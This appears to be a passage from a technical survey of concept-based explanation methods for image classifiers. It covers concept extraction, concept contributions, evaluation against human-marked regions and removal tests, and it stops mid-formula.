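TCAV and CBMs can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Three later methods, ACE, ICE and CRAFT, look for recurring patterns in a network's activations and leave people to name them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all three are versions of one calculation. A researcher puts the activations for images of a class into a table **A**, with one column per channel, and looks for two smaller tables such that

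**A** ≈ **U** **V**ᵀ.

Each column of **V** is a CAV, and each row of **U** lists how much of each concept an image, or a part of one, contains. The methods differ in what they allow the tables to hold:

- ACE cuts images into segments and groups the segments' activations into clusters, so each segment belongs to exactly one concept. A patch with both stripes and grass cannot be registered as both.
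- Principal component analysis, one option for ICE, requires perpendicular directions. It reconstructs the activations best but looks for variation, so it may miss a dog's head if every image of the class contains one.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses and ICE usually does, allows only zero or positive values. Concepts can combine but cannot cancel one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts.

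All three methods rank the concepts in a separate step, because a good reconstruction does not show that the class prediction depends on a concept. ACE uses TCAV scores, so its ranking describes how sensitive the network's output for a class is to each concept.

ICE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, can also give additive contributions for one image. It factorises the activations at every grid cell before average pooling, so each concept has a grid of amounts that serves as its concept map. A concept's contribution is the mean of its grid multiplied by the class's weight for the concept's direction. With a linear final layer, this weight equals the unscaled directional derivative, so the contribution is the class's sensitivity to the concept multiplied by the concept's mean amount.

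These shares add up to the logit of the reconstructed activations, which may differ from the original logit. If a researcher allowed only one concept for the zebra photograph, the closest reconstruction would keep the stripes and drop the grass. ICE would then report a contribution of 3 against a true logit of 4. Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in the logit cannot exceed the reconstruction error multiplied by the largest rate at which the logit can change with the activations. This bound may be loose. For this photograph, it permits an error of about 4.5, while the actual error is 1.

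*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, applies the factorisation to random crops of the images that the network assigns to a class, after average pooling. It includes misclassified images because the aim is to explain the network, not the labels. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that activate it most and factorises an earlier layer for only those crops, which can split the concept into clearer parts. It also draws a concept map for a single image by tracing the amount of a concept back to the pixels, for instance with Grad-CAM.

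In one example, a network classified an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt and what looked like ski pants, both common in training photographs of people with shovels. These names are the researchers' interpretation of the image crops, but they suggest a testable reason for the mistake.

CRAFT ranks concepts with Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network and repeats this many times. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

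*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*y* | all multipliers except the *i*-th)] / Var(*y*).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when all the other concepts stay fixed. The index therefore includes the concept's interactions with the others. It also covers large changes, which a gradient at a single point can miss.

A concept's Sobol index measures its share of the variance in the logit, which can differ from its share of the logit itself. In the zebra network, random multipliers produce nine times as much variance through stripes as through grass, because variance grows with the square of the weight. The Sobol indices are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, while the shares of the logit are 75% and 25%. The index also doesn't show whether a concept counts as evidence for or against the class, since stripes would still have an index of 0.9 if their weight were −3. CRAFT reports the indices for a class as a whole.

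A ranking for a class can be wrong about an individual image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues computed concept importance for each image and found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images of lemons. When a pile of round, yellow objects was most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The network also misclassified an orange as a lemon because of its peel. A class-level ranking would put peel first and reveal little about the errors associated with piles.

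The discovered concepts also depend on which images researchers use. Fel, Boutin and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the same class, matched the resulting directions and measured how much they differed. For ResNet50, the instability score was 0.08 for clustering, 0.14 for non-negative factorisation and 0.38 for principal component analysis, which had the best reconstruction. A concept that disappears when researchers use different photographs of the same class is unlikely to be a reason for the network's decisions.

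### When the shares do not add up

In a network with a linear final layer, several reasonable definitions of a contribution agree. Kůr and colleagues prove this for three of them: removing a concept, adding it to an empty image, and multiplying its amount by the gradient. These definitions can disagree when later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the class score is 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the scores of two concepts, both equal to 1. The class score is 1, and it would be 0 with both concepts absent. Removal and the gradient each give either concept a contribution of 0, while adding it to an empty image gives 1.

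| Definition of the contribution | Concept *a* | Concept *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × concept score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the class score when the concept is removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in the class score when the concept is added to an empty image | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients raise both concepts together from zero to their actual values and add up the effect of each along the way. Each concept raises the score only in the first half of this path. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a concept's effect over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. Here the first concept added gets 1 and the second gets 0, so each averages 0.5.

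Kůr and colleagues distinguish two errors that can arise in this kind of calculation. The reconstructed activations may give a different class score from the original ones, and the contributions may not add up to the reconstructed score. A perfect reconstruction would remove only the first error. The second depends on how nonlinear the later layers are, which is one reason to compute contributions near the end of a network.

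The numbers in the table are all correct, since removing either concept leaves the score unchanged and either concept alone is enough to produce it. Researchers cannot observe the reasons inside a trained network, and they have not agreed on which quantity to look for, so they have no known right answer for contributions. Requiring contributions to add up to the score rules out some definitions but leaves more than one. For example, a method that divides the score equally among all concepts would meet this requirement.

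### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a different objection to TCAV. Ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. The paper therefore starts with a completeness score for a whole set of concepts:

*η* = (accuracy from the concept scores alone − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original network − chance accuracy).

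Yeh and colleagues measure the accuracy in the numerator by training a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, then running the original network's remaining layers on those activations. If the original network is right 90% of the time, the concepts alone give 70% accuracy, and guessing gives 10%, the completeness score is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75.

ConceptSHAP then uses Shapley values to divide this score among the *m* concepts:

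*s*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] · [*η*(*S* with *i*) − *η*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over every set of concepts that leaves out concept *i*. The last bracket is the gain in completeness from adding the concept, and the fraction before it makes the sum an average over all orders of arrival. Ten concepts already have 1,024 possible subsets.

ConceptSHAP helps when concepts matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of independent concepts is present. If all but one of the concepts are known, the best prediction is no better than chance, so the completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. ConceptSHAP gives every concept an equal share, whereas TCAV may miss them all because it assumes that each concept has a roughly linear effect.

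The shares are additive, but they divide accuracy across a dataset, or across one class in a second version of the method, rather than the logit of a particular photograph. They can also credit a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose that in a dataset all zebras, and no other animals, are both striped and black-and-white, and that the network uses only stripes. The small network can learn to convert a black-and-white score into the activations for stripes, so either concept alone gives full completeness, and ConceptSHAP would assign 0.5 to each. The completeness score measures whether the concepts contain enough information to make the prediction, not whether the network used them.

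### Methods that give a map and a contribution

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, treats each channel as a concept and divides the logit backwards through the network. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. In the simplest form of that technique, an activation *a*ⱼ receives the relevance

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ) · *R*ₖ,

so each unit *k* passes its relevance *R*ₖ back in proportion to what it received from each activation through the weights *w*. The process starts with the logit. At a chosen layer, the total relevance of a channel is its contribution, and tracing that channel's relevance further back to the pixels gives its map. The result describes one image and is an additive share, apart from what biases and the small terms that stabilise the division absorb. In the zebra network it gives 3 and 1. The channels come without names,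 however, and Kuroki and Yamasaki count the difficulty of telling what each concept represents as a weakness of the method.

WWW, which Ahn, Kim and Kim introduced in 2024, names each channel by collecting the images that activate it most and using CLIP to find words that fit them. For a given image, it takes the concept's region from the channel's activation map and its contribution from an approximate Shapley value. Kuroki and Yamasaki point out that this restricts the contributions to concepts in the last block of layers. In their example, a photograph of a tench, WWW linked several channels with similar regions to "fish", so the explanation split one concept into several entries, any of which might look less important than the whole concept.

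Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, starts from a CAV instead of a single channel and estimates the concept's contribution with a generalised form of integrated gradients. Unlike a TCAV score, this estimate has a size as well as a direction, and it can describe one image or the average over a class. Integrated gradients help with saturation but do not stop two CAVs from overlapping.

Kuroki and Yamasaki designed CE-FAM to give every named concept one region and one contribution. The method adds a small branch to a trained classifier and trains the branch to reproduce CLIP's embedding of each image. The concept score is the similarity between the branch's output and CLIP's embedding of a word such as "yellow". To locate the concept in the image, CE-FAM applies Grad-CAM to this score at each layer and picks the layer whose most relevant channels affect the score most. Kuroki and Yamasaki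 report that CE-FAM agrees better overall with marked regions than WWW and CLIP-Dissect do.

CE-FAM ranks the channels by their gradient weight times their mean activation and selects the highest-ranked ones, for example the top 20. It replaces the values of these channels, one channel at a time, with the average over all channels in the layer and records the class probability after each step. The contribution is the area that summarises the fall in probability. It measures the effect of an intervention on one image, and the contributions of different concepts need not add up to the class score. A negative contribution means that replacing the values raised the class probability.

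Because the masking acts on channels rather than directly on concepts, "fish" and "scales" will receive nearly the same contribution if they depend on nearly the same 20 channels, even if the classifier uses only one of the two properties. The concept's name comes from CLIP, so an error in the branch can give a correctly measured contribution the wrong name.

Kuroki and Yamasaki examined a photograph of an indigo bunting that ResNet50 had mistaken for a goldfinch. In the explanation for "indigo bunting", the concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution, and ResNet50 classified the bird correctly after the researchers covered the yellow regions. This supports the explanation for that photograph, since they changed the image and not just the channels that CE-FAM had selected. They had no ground truth for testing the contributions more widely and judged them by inspecting examples.

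### Present but unused: a deepfake detector

*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) shows how much a concept map can leave out. It studies a deepfake detector that classifies images of faces as real or manipulated. The researchers extracted 16 concepts from one of the detector's later layers and learned two directions for each, one for detecting the concept and one for changing its amount.

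The paper then draws two kinds of map. A concept detection map is binary and marks each cell where the activation passes the concept's threshold. A concept contribution map shows how much the concept changes the class logit in each part of the image, compared with an artificial baseline where every concept detector is exactly at its threshold. The contributions depend on this baseline. Raising the zebra network's baseline stripes score from 0 to 0.5, for example, would reduce the contribution of stripes from 3 to 1.5.

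The detector registered the concepts *c*6, which the researchers named "background", and *c*0, which they named "real skin", in every real and every manipulated test image. The sensitivity scores for *c*6 were only −0.13 for "real" and 0.03 for "fake", while those for *c*0 were 0.73 and −0.29. A list of detected concepts would not show this difference. Vanian and colleagues conclude that the detector does not use *c*6 to tell real faces from fake ones.

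A concept can distinguish the classes without having much effect on the decision. The detector registered *c*15, around the mouth, in 89% of the real test images but only 7% of those from one face-swapping method. Its sensitivity score for "real" was 0.09, and Vanian and colleagues consider its effect on the logit negligible. Someone who compared only how often the concept occurred in the two groups would probably have called it important.

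These sensitivity scores have the usual limitations of gradients and directions. The concepts are also specific to one network and one dataset, and the paper acknowledges that a different network and dataset would probably need their own set of concepts. But the comparison of *c*0 with *c*6 does not depend on their names. Both are always present, yet their results on the same sensitivity test are very different.

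### FaCT: contributions that sum to the logit

Apart from CBMs, the methods above estimate contributions in networks that were not designed for this. FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, changes the network so that contributions can be computed exactly. It combines sparse autoencoders with B-cos layers.

A sparse autoencoder represents the activations at each grid cell as a mixture of a few concepts from a large collection. FaCT uses 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and in most versions allows between 8 and 32 of them to be active in a cell. Unlike ICE or CRAFT, it feeds the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network to make its predictions. The prediction therefore also lacks whatever the reconstruction loses, so the explained score equals the actual one. All classes share the same concepts. When a model misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, the researchers could see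 that concepts such as balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both logits.

A B-cos layer has no bias and computes each output as

*f*(*x*) = (*w* · *x*) · |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(B−1) = *w̃*(*x*) · *x*,

where *w* has length 1 and cos(*w*, *x*) measures how closely the input points in the same direction as the weights. The middle expression is nonlinear, but for any given input it equals a weighted sum with the weights *w̃*(*x*). Take *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *x* = (4, 3) and B = 2. The product *w* · *x* is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. The weights for this input are (0.576, 0.768), and each of the two inputs contributes 2.304.

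A chain of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum for each image. FaCT can therefore write the logit as

*y* = Σₖ Σᵤ *w̃*ₖ(*u*) · *U*ₖ(*u*),

where *U*ₖ(*u*) is the amount of concept *k* in cell *u*. The inner sum is the contribution of the concept to one image's logit. The same calculation works backwards from a concept to the image, so the contributions of the pixels sum to the concept score. The autoencoder does not break the chain, because it has no biases and its ReLU only multiplies each value by 0 or 1. FaCT can also divide a late concept into earlier ones: in one example, "curve" contributes 2.9% of the score for "wheel".

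By default, the pixel map explains the concept score, not the concept's contribution to the class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also derived a map of the contribution, but noticed no difference between the two maps in their experiments. The deepfake detector is a reason not to assume that the maps match for every network. The number beside FaCT's map still shows whether the concept contributed to the class.

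The guarantee ensures that nothing is missing from the sum, but a concept's share of the sum is not the same as the effect of removing that concept, because the weights change with the input. In the two-input example, both shares are 2.304, but setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2.688 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3.168. The shares still ranked concepts better than sensitivity or Sobol indices in the researchers' concept-deletion tests. Sobol indices were also hard to use with so many concepts, because even a reduced version needed more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

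The guarantee also does not cover the choice of concepts. Training runs with different sparsity settings produced similar but not identical sets of concepts, with stability scores of 0.70 and 0.76, where 1 means a perfect match. Some early layers also had a few concepts that were active in every image and contributed to every decision. The researchers suspect that these represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for its reconstruction. Such a concept can have a large and exactly calculated contribution without corresponding to anything a person would recognise in the image.

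People still have to work out what each concept means. In the basketball example, the researchers described two of the shared concepts as "person with shirt" and "limbs". When they used CLIP-Dissect to name the same concepts automatically, the best labels among its top three suggestions were "rugby" and "flexible". The names don't change the contributions, but a user who reads "rugby" would get a different explanation of the mistake. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful contributions do not guarantee interpretable concepts, and participants in their user study gave some concepts low ratings.

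## Comparing maps with regions marked by people

A simple way to check a heatmap is to compare it with a region that a person has outlined in the image. Many image collections already include outlines of objects, parts and materials, so the comparison often requires no new labelling. But researchers score the match in several ways, and two scores can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders.

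### How to score a match

The pointing game uses only the brightest point of a map. The map scores a hit if that point lies inside the marked region, and a method's score is its share of hits over many images.

The energy pointing game (EPG), which Wang and colleagues introduced with Score-CAM, uses every positive value. If *M*(*u*) is the map's value in cell *u*, with negative values set to zero, and *R* is the marked region, then

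EPG = (sum of *M*(*u*) over the cells in *R*) / (sum of *M*(*u*) over all cells).

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the researcher first turns the map into a region by keeping the cells whose values reach a threshold. IoU is the number of cells in both this region and the marked one, divided by the number of cells in at least one of them.

Take an image with four cells in a row, of which somebody has marked the first two.

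| Map | Pointing game | EPG | IoU at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | hit | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | hit | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | no single brightest cell | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The EPG is higher for (10, 0, 0, 0) because its only nonzero value lies inside the marked region, even though the map misses half of that region. IoU is higher for (6, 2, 1, 1), which covers the whole region. The uniform map contains no information, yet its EPG equals the marked region's share of the image. If an object fills 60% of a photograph, a uniform map has an EPG of 0.6, so an EPG means little without the size of the region.

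IoU depends on the threshold. The map (6, 2, 1, 1) gets a perfect score at a threshold of 2, but only 0.5 at a threshold of 1 or 3. This caused trouble in research on object localisation, where the task was to find an object's position using a classifier trained with only image labels. Class activation maps were the usual starting point, and later papers reported steady gains over them. Choe and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, pointed out that researchers had been using marked regions, often those of the test images, to choose thresholds and other settings. They set aside marked images for tuning and gave every method the same number of attempts. Under this protocol, five newer methods had no substantial advantage over the original class activation map.

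Kuroki and Yamasaki avoid choosing a threshold. Their normalised region accuracy (NRA) computes the IoU for the top 1% of pixels, the top 2% and so on, and takes the area under the resulting curve (AUC). It then places this area on a scale between a random map and an ideal one:

NRA = (AUC − AUC of a random map) / (AUC of an ideal map − AUC of a random map).

For the four-cell image, one can keep the top one, two, three and four cells in turn and average the four IoUs. The map (4, 2, 3, 1) gives 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which average 0.5. An ideal map averages 0.667 and a random ordering of the cells averages 0.399, so the NRA is about 0.38.

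The normalisation matters because even an ideal map gets a low AUC when the region is small. In Kuroki and Yamasaki's main test collection, an ideal map has an average AUC of 0.089 for object parts, compared with 0.220 for whole objects, because most thresholds select far more of the image than a part covers. However, NRA uses only the order of the values, so the maps (6, 2, 1, 1) and (100, 2, 1, 1) get the same score, although their EPGs are 0.8 and 0.98.

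The Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS) is a looser version of the pointing game for concept maps. Huang and colleagues (2024) designed it for concept bottleneck models (CBMs), and Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) adapted it to marked regions in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*. The adapted version takes an image that contains the concept, draws a Grad-CAM map of the concept score and centres a 90×90 pixel window on the brightest point. It is a hit if any part of the window touches the marked region. The CTS is the hit rate for each concept, averaged across concepts. A concept that the model lacks counts as a miss.

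The window makes the test lenient. In a 224×224 image, a 20×20-pixel part covers less than 1% of the area, but any peak inside a 110×110-pixel square, which covers 24% of the image, counts as a hit. Yan and colleagues therefore describe the CTS as an upper bound on the share of peaks that fall inside the region.

### What a good match can establish

The main objection to all these scores is that a marked region shows where a concept is, not necessarily what the model used. For the zebra network that ignores stripes, the misleading stripes map has an EPG of 1 and the true class map has an EPG of 0. This objection is hard to answer for class maps because nobody can outline the evidence without already knowing how the network decides.

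The claim in a concept map is narrower. Aysel and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose prediction of "rhinoceros" is explained mainly by the concept "horn". A reader will expect the photograph to show a horn and the map for "horn" to cover that horn. If the map lies elsewhere, something is wrong with the explanation, even if the classifier is accurate. The network may detect something other than horns, the concept may have the wrong name, or the method that produced the map may be at fault.

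This reply seems right to me only as a defence of the test as a way to find errors.

 A misplaced map is a warning, but a well-placed one leaves open whether the class score depends on the concept.

The reply also does not help with concepts that have no specific location. Aysel and colleagues had to leave out 23 of the 112 concepts in their bird data, such as overall size and shape, because no body part corresponds to them.

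### Maps of named concepts in ordinary classifiers

Kuroki and Yamasaki compared CE-FAM, which combines many channels into one map per concept, with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which match concepts to single channels. Their main test used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with outlines for 861 objects, parts, colours and materials. They counted a map as a hit if its NRA exceeded 0.5. The results for ResNet50, averaged over the four types of concept, were:

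| Method | NRA, best of four maps | Hit rate, best of four maps | NRA, first-ranked map | Hit rate, first-ranked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 0.361 | 24.7% | 0.239 | 14.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.334 | 19.9% | 0.220 | 10.5% |
| WWW | 0.278 | 11.4% | 0.180 | 4.8% |

Each method can produce several maps for a concept. CE-FAM produces one per layer, and the other methods produce one per matching channel. For the "best of four" columns, Kuroki and Yamasaki used the map with the highest NRA among each method's top four. Choosing that map requires the outline, which a user would not have. The first-ranked maps are closer to what a user would see. CE-FAM still leads on these, but about 85% of its first-ranked maps miss.

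The NRA averages are also biased in favour of CLIP-Dissect and WWW, because they exclude every concept for which those methods found no matching channel. CE-FAM draws a map for every concept, including the difficult ones. The hit rate avoids this problem by dividing by all the samples. The effect is clearest on ImageNet-S, which adds outlines of the labelled objects to ImageNet photographs. With the smaller classifier, ResNet18, CE-FAM has a lower NRA than CLIP-Dissect (0.492 against 0.563) but about twice the hit rate (53.1% against 26.0%).

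With ResNet50, CE-FAM's hit rate on ImageNet-S is 74.4%, compared with 67.4% for WWW and 66.2% for CLIP-Dissect. These figures are much higher than on Broden, but the test is easier because the concepts are the objects the classifier was trained to recognise. The largest gap is for a vision transformer, where CE-FAM reaches 78.3% and the other two methods stay below 5%. Single channels seem to locate objects particularly poorly in that network.

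CE-FAM does worse on colours, where its best-of-four hit rate on Broden is 11.4%, compared with 27.0% for CLIP-Dissect. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels in the early layers are enough to represent a colour, and that adding more only adds noise.

Another reason for caution about these scores is that CE-FAM's maps show which regions affect the branch that imitates CLIP. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a stronger model, SigLIP, the best-of-four hit rate on Broden rose from 24.7% to 29.5%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the branch.

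### Important concepts that are absent or misplaced

Aysel and colleagues fitted a CBM to a trained network, using CAVs as its concepts, and tested it on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB). This dataset has about 11,800 photographs of 200 species, labelled with attributes and the positions of body parts. For each photograph, they ranked the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class. Their concept existence metric is the share of the top-ranked concepts that are labelled as present in the photograph.

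The top concept was present in only 49.3% of the test images, or 55.4% of those that the model classified correctly. For example, the top concept for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat". Ranking concepts by their scores alone, without the class weights, raised the result to 84.3%, so the weights had moved many absent concepts to the top of the list.

The existence metric counts every absent concept as a failure, even though a concept's absence can be a legitimate reason for a decision.

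Aysel and colleagues test the maps with the concept location metric. They weight the activation maps by the CAV, keep the brightest part of the result and check whether it contains the centre of the relevant body part. The table compares their results for the top-ranked concept with the rate expected if the kept area were placed at random.

| Share of the image kept | Contains the centre of the part | Random placement |
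|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps did only 5 to 9 percentage points better than random placement. This small advantage may come from locating the bird rather than the part. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the entire body, and a map for "blue crown" marked an area near the leg. Aysel and colleagues call their metrics sanity checks and do not claim that the metrics measure how useful an explanation is.

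### Training a model to put its concepts in the right place

Yan and colleagues designed a CBM, EA-CBM, that learns from outlines as well as labels. It starts from a 16×16 grid of features from CLIP's image encoder. For each concept, it computes a weighted sum of the channels in each cell, plus a constant. These values form the concept map, and their mean is the concept score. A linear layer then computes the class scores from the standardised concept scores. The concept map is therefore part of the calculation, as in the zebra network, and does not have to be estimated afterwards.

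Three training objectives use the outlines:

- Region-filter matching averages the features inside an outline and trains the weights of the matching concept to fit them better than those of other concepts do.
- Spatial grounding raises the map's values inside the outline and lowers them outside. It gives both areas equal weight, so a small part counts as much as its surroundings.
- Matched perturbations obscure the part in one copy of the image and other areas in further copies. They train the concept score to fall more when its own part disappears.

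After training, the model needs only the image. Yan and colleagues compared it with twelve other CBMs on six datasets. They also trained a version without the three objectives. In the table, the figures for the best rival are averages of three runs, while those for each version of EA-CBM come from a single run.

| Dataset | CTS, best rival | CTS, EA-CBM | CTS without region objectives | Class accuracy with / without them |
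|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 56.0 | 83.6 | 39.9 | 88.3 / 88.6 |
| Pascal-Part (animals, vehicles and other objects) | 59.5 | 89.7 | 35.6 | 96.5 / 96.7 |
| MonuMAI (building facades) | 64.5 | 91.3 | 49.2 | 93.5 / 91.9 |
| FunnyBirds (computer-generated birds) | 88.2 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 94.6 / 94.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 56.2 | 98.4 | 17.8 | 85.9 / 86.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3 | 99.9 | 64.8 | 41.2 / 40.9 |

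Without the region objectives, the CTS fell by 35.1 to 80.6 points. Class accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less on five datasets and by 1.6 on MonuMAI, and the quality of the concept predictions also changed little. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the two versions used such different regions. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because the two versions share a design and a scoring method.

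The comparison with rival models is harder to interpret because EA-CBM trained on the kind of outline used in the CTS, and most of its rivals did not. On CUB, its training regions were squares around the same body-part positions that the test uses. Training on outlines does not guarantee success, though, since PGCM also trained on them and scored between 46.2 and 73.0. EA-CBM beat the best rival on every dataset even with outlines on only 5% of the training images (53 photographs for MonuMAI and 200 for CUB).

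The maps are another source of uncertainty. Some of the competing models compute concepts from a single summary of the whole image, so Yan and colleagues had to draw those models' Grad-CAM maps one layer earlier than EA-CBM's. Wall and colleagues found that the choice of layer can completely change a transformer's Grad-CAM map. Some of the competing models' misses may therefore come from Grad-CAM rather than the models.

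Hit rates also rise with region size. For concept embedding models on PACO-LVIS, the rate is 33% for parts that cover less than 1% of the image and 88% for those that cover more than 20%. EA-CBM's lead is largest on the smallest parts, where its hit rate averages 83.8% over five datasets, compared with 38.8–52.1% for three leading alternatives. The lenient window sometimes raises the alternatives' scores. For example, one model's peak for "lipstick" was on the chin but still counted as a hit.

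A cell in a late transformer layer can hold information from anywhere in the image, so a high CTS does not prove that the evidence came from the marked part. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested how the concept scores changed when they removed the part.

### The bird's head as a substitute for its other parts

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trace some misplaced concepts to the labels. Most CBM research on CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote across that species' photographs. A bird whose legs are hidden still has a label for leg colour. The shared labels match the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A model could predict all the shared labels correctly by recognising the species, without detecting the parts they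 describe.

To find out where the evidence comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained a network whose features each depend on a single patch of 33×33 pixels. The concept score is the best match over all patches, so they could trace it exactly to one patch. This avoids the doubt about Grad-CAM, whose maps are estimates. They then measured how often the patch was no further from the correct body part than 15% of the diagonal length of the box around the bird.

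With the species-wide labels, the patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is very informative about the species. When the researchers trained a network of the same design on the annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. The figures for tails and legs remained low, at 8% and 4%.

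Results from blurring the photographs support this account. With species-wide labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. The network responded to local evidence, but often not to the part named in the concept. It still agreed with the species-wide labels 90% of the time.

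The audit also suggests that concept scores in ordinary networks contain much more information than the named concepts. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained identified the species 37.5% of the time using a photograph's true annotations. A linear classifier reached 43% using the concept scores of the patch-based network, and 72% using those of a ResNet50, which can use most of the image. The annotations are noisy, and the two networks differ in more than patch size, so these figures do not isolate a single cause. But they fit the idea that ResNet50's concept scores include considerable information about the species from outside the relevant part.

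Even a perfect map of every concept score would not fully explain a concept embedding model's decision. These models identified the species 76.9% of the time, but a linear classifier given only their concept scores reached 69.7%. The remaining information was in the vectors that accompany the scores, and comparing concept maps with marked regions could not have revealed this.

### When no annotation fits the concept

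These tests all require people to have marked the concept, but the standard part annotations leave out many of the concepts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found in FaCT.

Their C²-score asks for consistency instead: a concept should mark similar things in different photographs. It uses DINOv2, an image network that learned without labels and tends to give similar features to corresponding parts of different objects. The calculation has four steps:

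1. Compute DINOv2's features for every pixel of image *I*.
2. Average these features, using the concept map as weights. The resulting vector *e*(*I*) describes what the concept marks in that image.
3. Compare the vectors of different images: consistency = Σ *s*(*I*) · *s*(*J*) · cos(*e*(*I*), *e*(*J*)), where the sum runs over all pairs of different images and *s* is the concept score, scaled to add up to 1 over the images.
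4. Average the consistency over all concepts and subtract the consistency of random maps.

The subtraction makes methods that find separate concepts for each class, such as CRAFT, comparable with methods that share concepts across classes. Random maps reach a consistency of 0.40 within a class, because photographs of one class closely resemble each other, but only 0.0005 across all of ImageNet.

In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's individual channels. The score also agreed to some extent with human judgement. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared it with 38 people's ratings of how interpretable the concepts were. The score's ranking of the concepts correlated positively with every participant's ranking, with a correlation above 0.4 for 33 participants and above 0.7 for 20. The researchers had designed the study for another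 purpose, and note that a dedicated one could reveal more.

Consistency is a weaker requirement than correct location. Suppose DINOv2 represents stripes as (1, 0) and grass as (0, 1). A map that marks stripes in one photograph and grass in another gives a cosine of 0, and one that marks stripes in both gives 1. But a map that spreads evenly over stripes and grass gives (0.5, 0.5) for both photographs, so its cosine is also 1. A concept that always includes the background can therefore score as well as one that isolates the animal. The score also depends on which things DINOv2 represents similarly. If it represents a yellow bus and a lemon very differently, a perfectly consistent concept of "yellow" could get a low score.

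*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the C²-score alongside tests that rely on annotations. The method discovers 8,192 concepts in CLIP's patch features and names them automatically. The paper measures locality as the highest IoU between a concept's active region and any annotated part, and impurity as how widely the concept's activation spreads over different parts. Both measures have drawbacks for discovered concepts. Taking the highest IoU gives a concept many chances to match some part, and a concept such as "fur" will look impure because fur covers several parts.

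CFM's C²-score was 0.465, while the two rival methods scored just under 0.30. Wittenmayer and colleagues also asked five people to rate each of about 1,000 CFM concepts, and more than half of the concepts were rated mostly or completely consistent. To check the concepts' names, they had the language model GPT-5-mini judge whether each photograph contained the ten concepts that CFM ranked highest. This check is similar to the concept existence metric but uses no human labels, so it is subject to the model's mistakes instead of the annotators'.

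The choice between these measures can affect how researchers build a method. When Wittenmayer and colleagues increased the number of concepts from about 4,000 to 16,000, the C²-score fell from 0.488 to 0.418, but locality on annotated object parts rose slightly, from 43.9% to 44.6%. A larger set gives each annotated part more concepts that might match it, but the average concept becomes less consistent. The team chose about 8,000 concepts, partly because that number gave the best results when they used CFM to divide images into labelled regions.

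## Removing image regions and measuring the change in prediction

A map can match a human-marked region perfectly even if the network did not use that region. Removal tests check for this error by changing the image. If a map correctly shows where the evidence for a class lies, covering the parts of the image where the map is brightest should lower the probability of that class more than covering other parts does. These tests need no human annotations because they compare the map with the network's own behaviour. *RISE* (2018) introduced two widely used versions, the deletion and insertion tests, and argued that a measure that depends on people cannot establish whether an explanation has found the true cause of a decision.

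### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the regions of the image, which may be pixels or larger patches, by their values in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked region with a reference, such as black or a blurred copy of the image. Run the network and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue until none of the original image remains.
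4. Average the recorded probabilities.

If *p*(*k*) is the probability after replacing the top *k* of *N* regions, the result is

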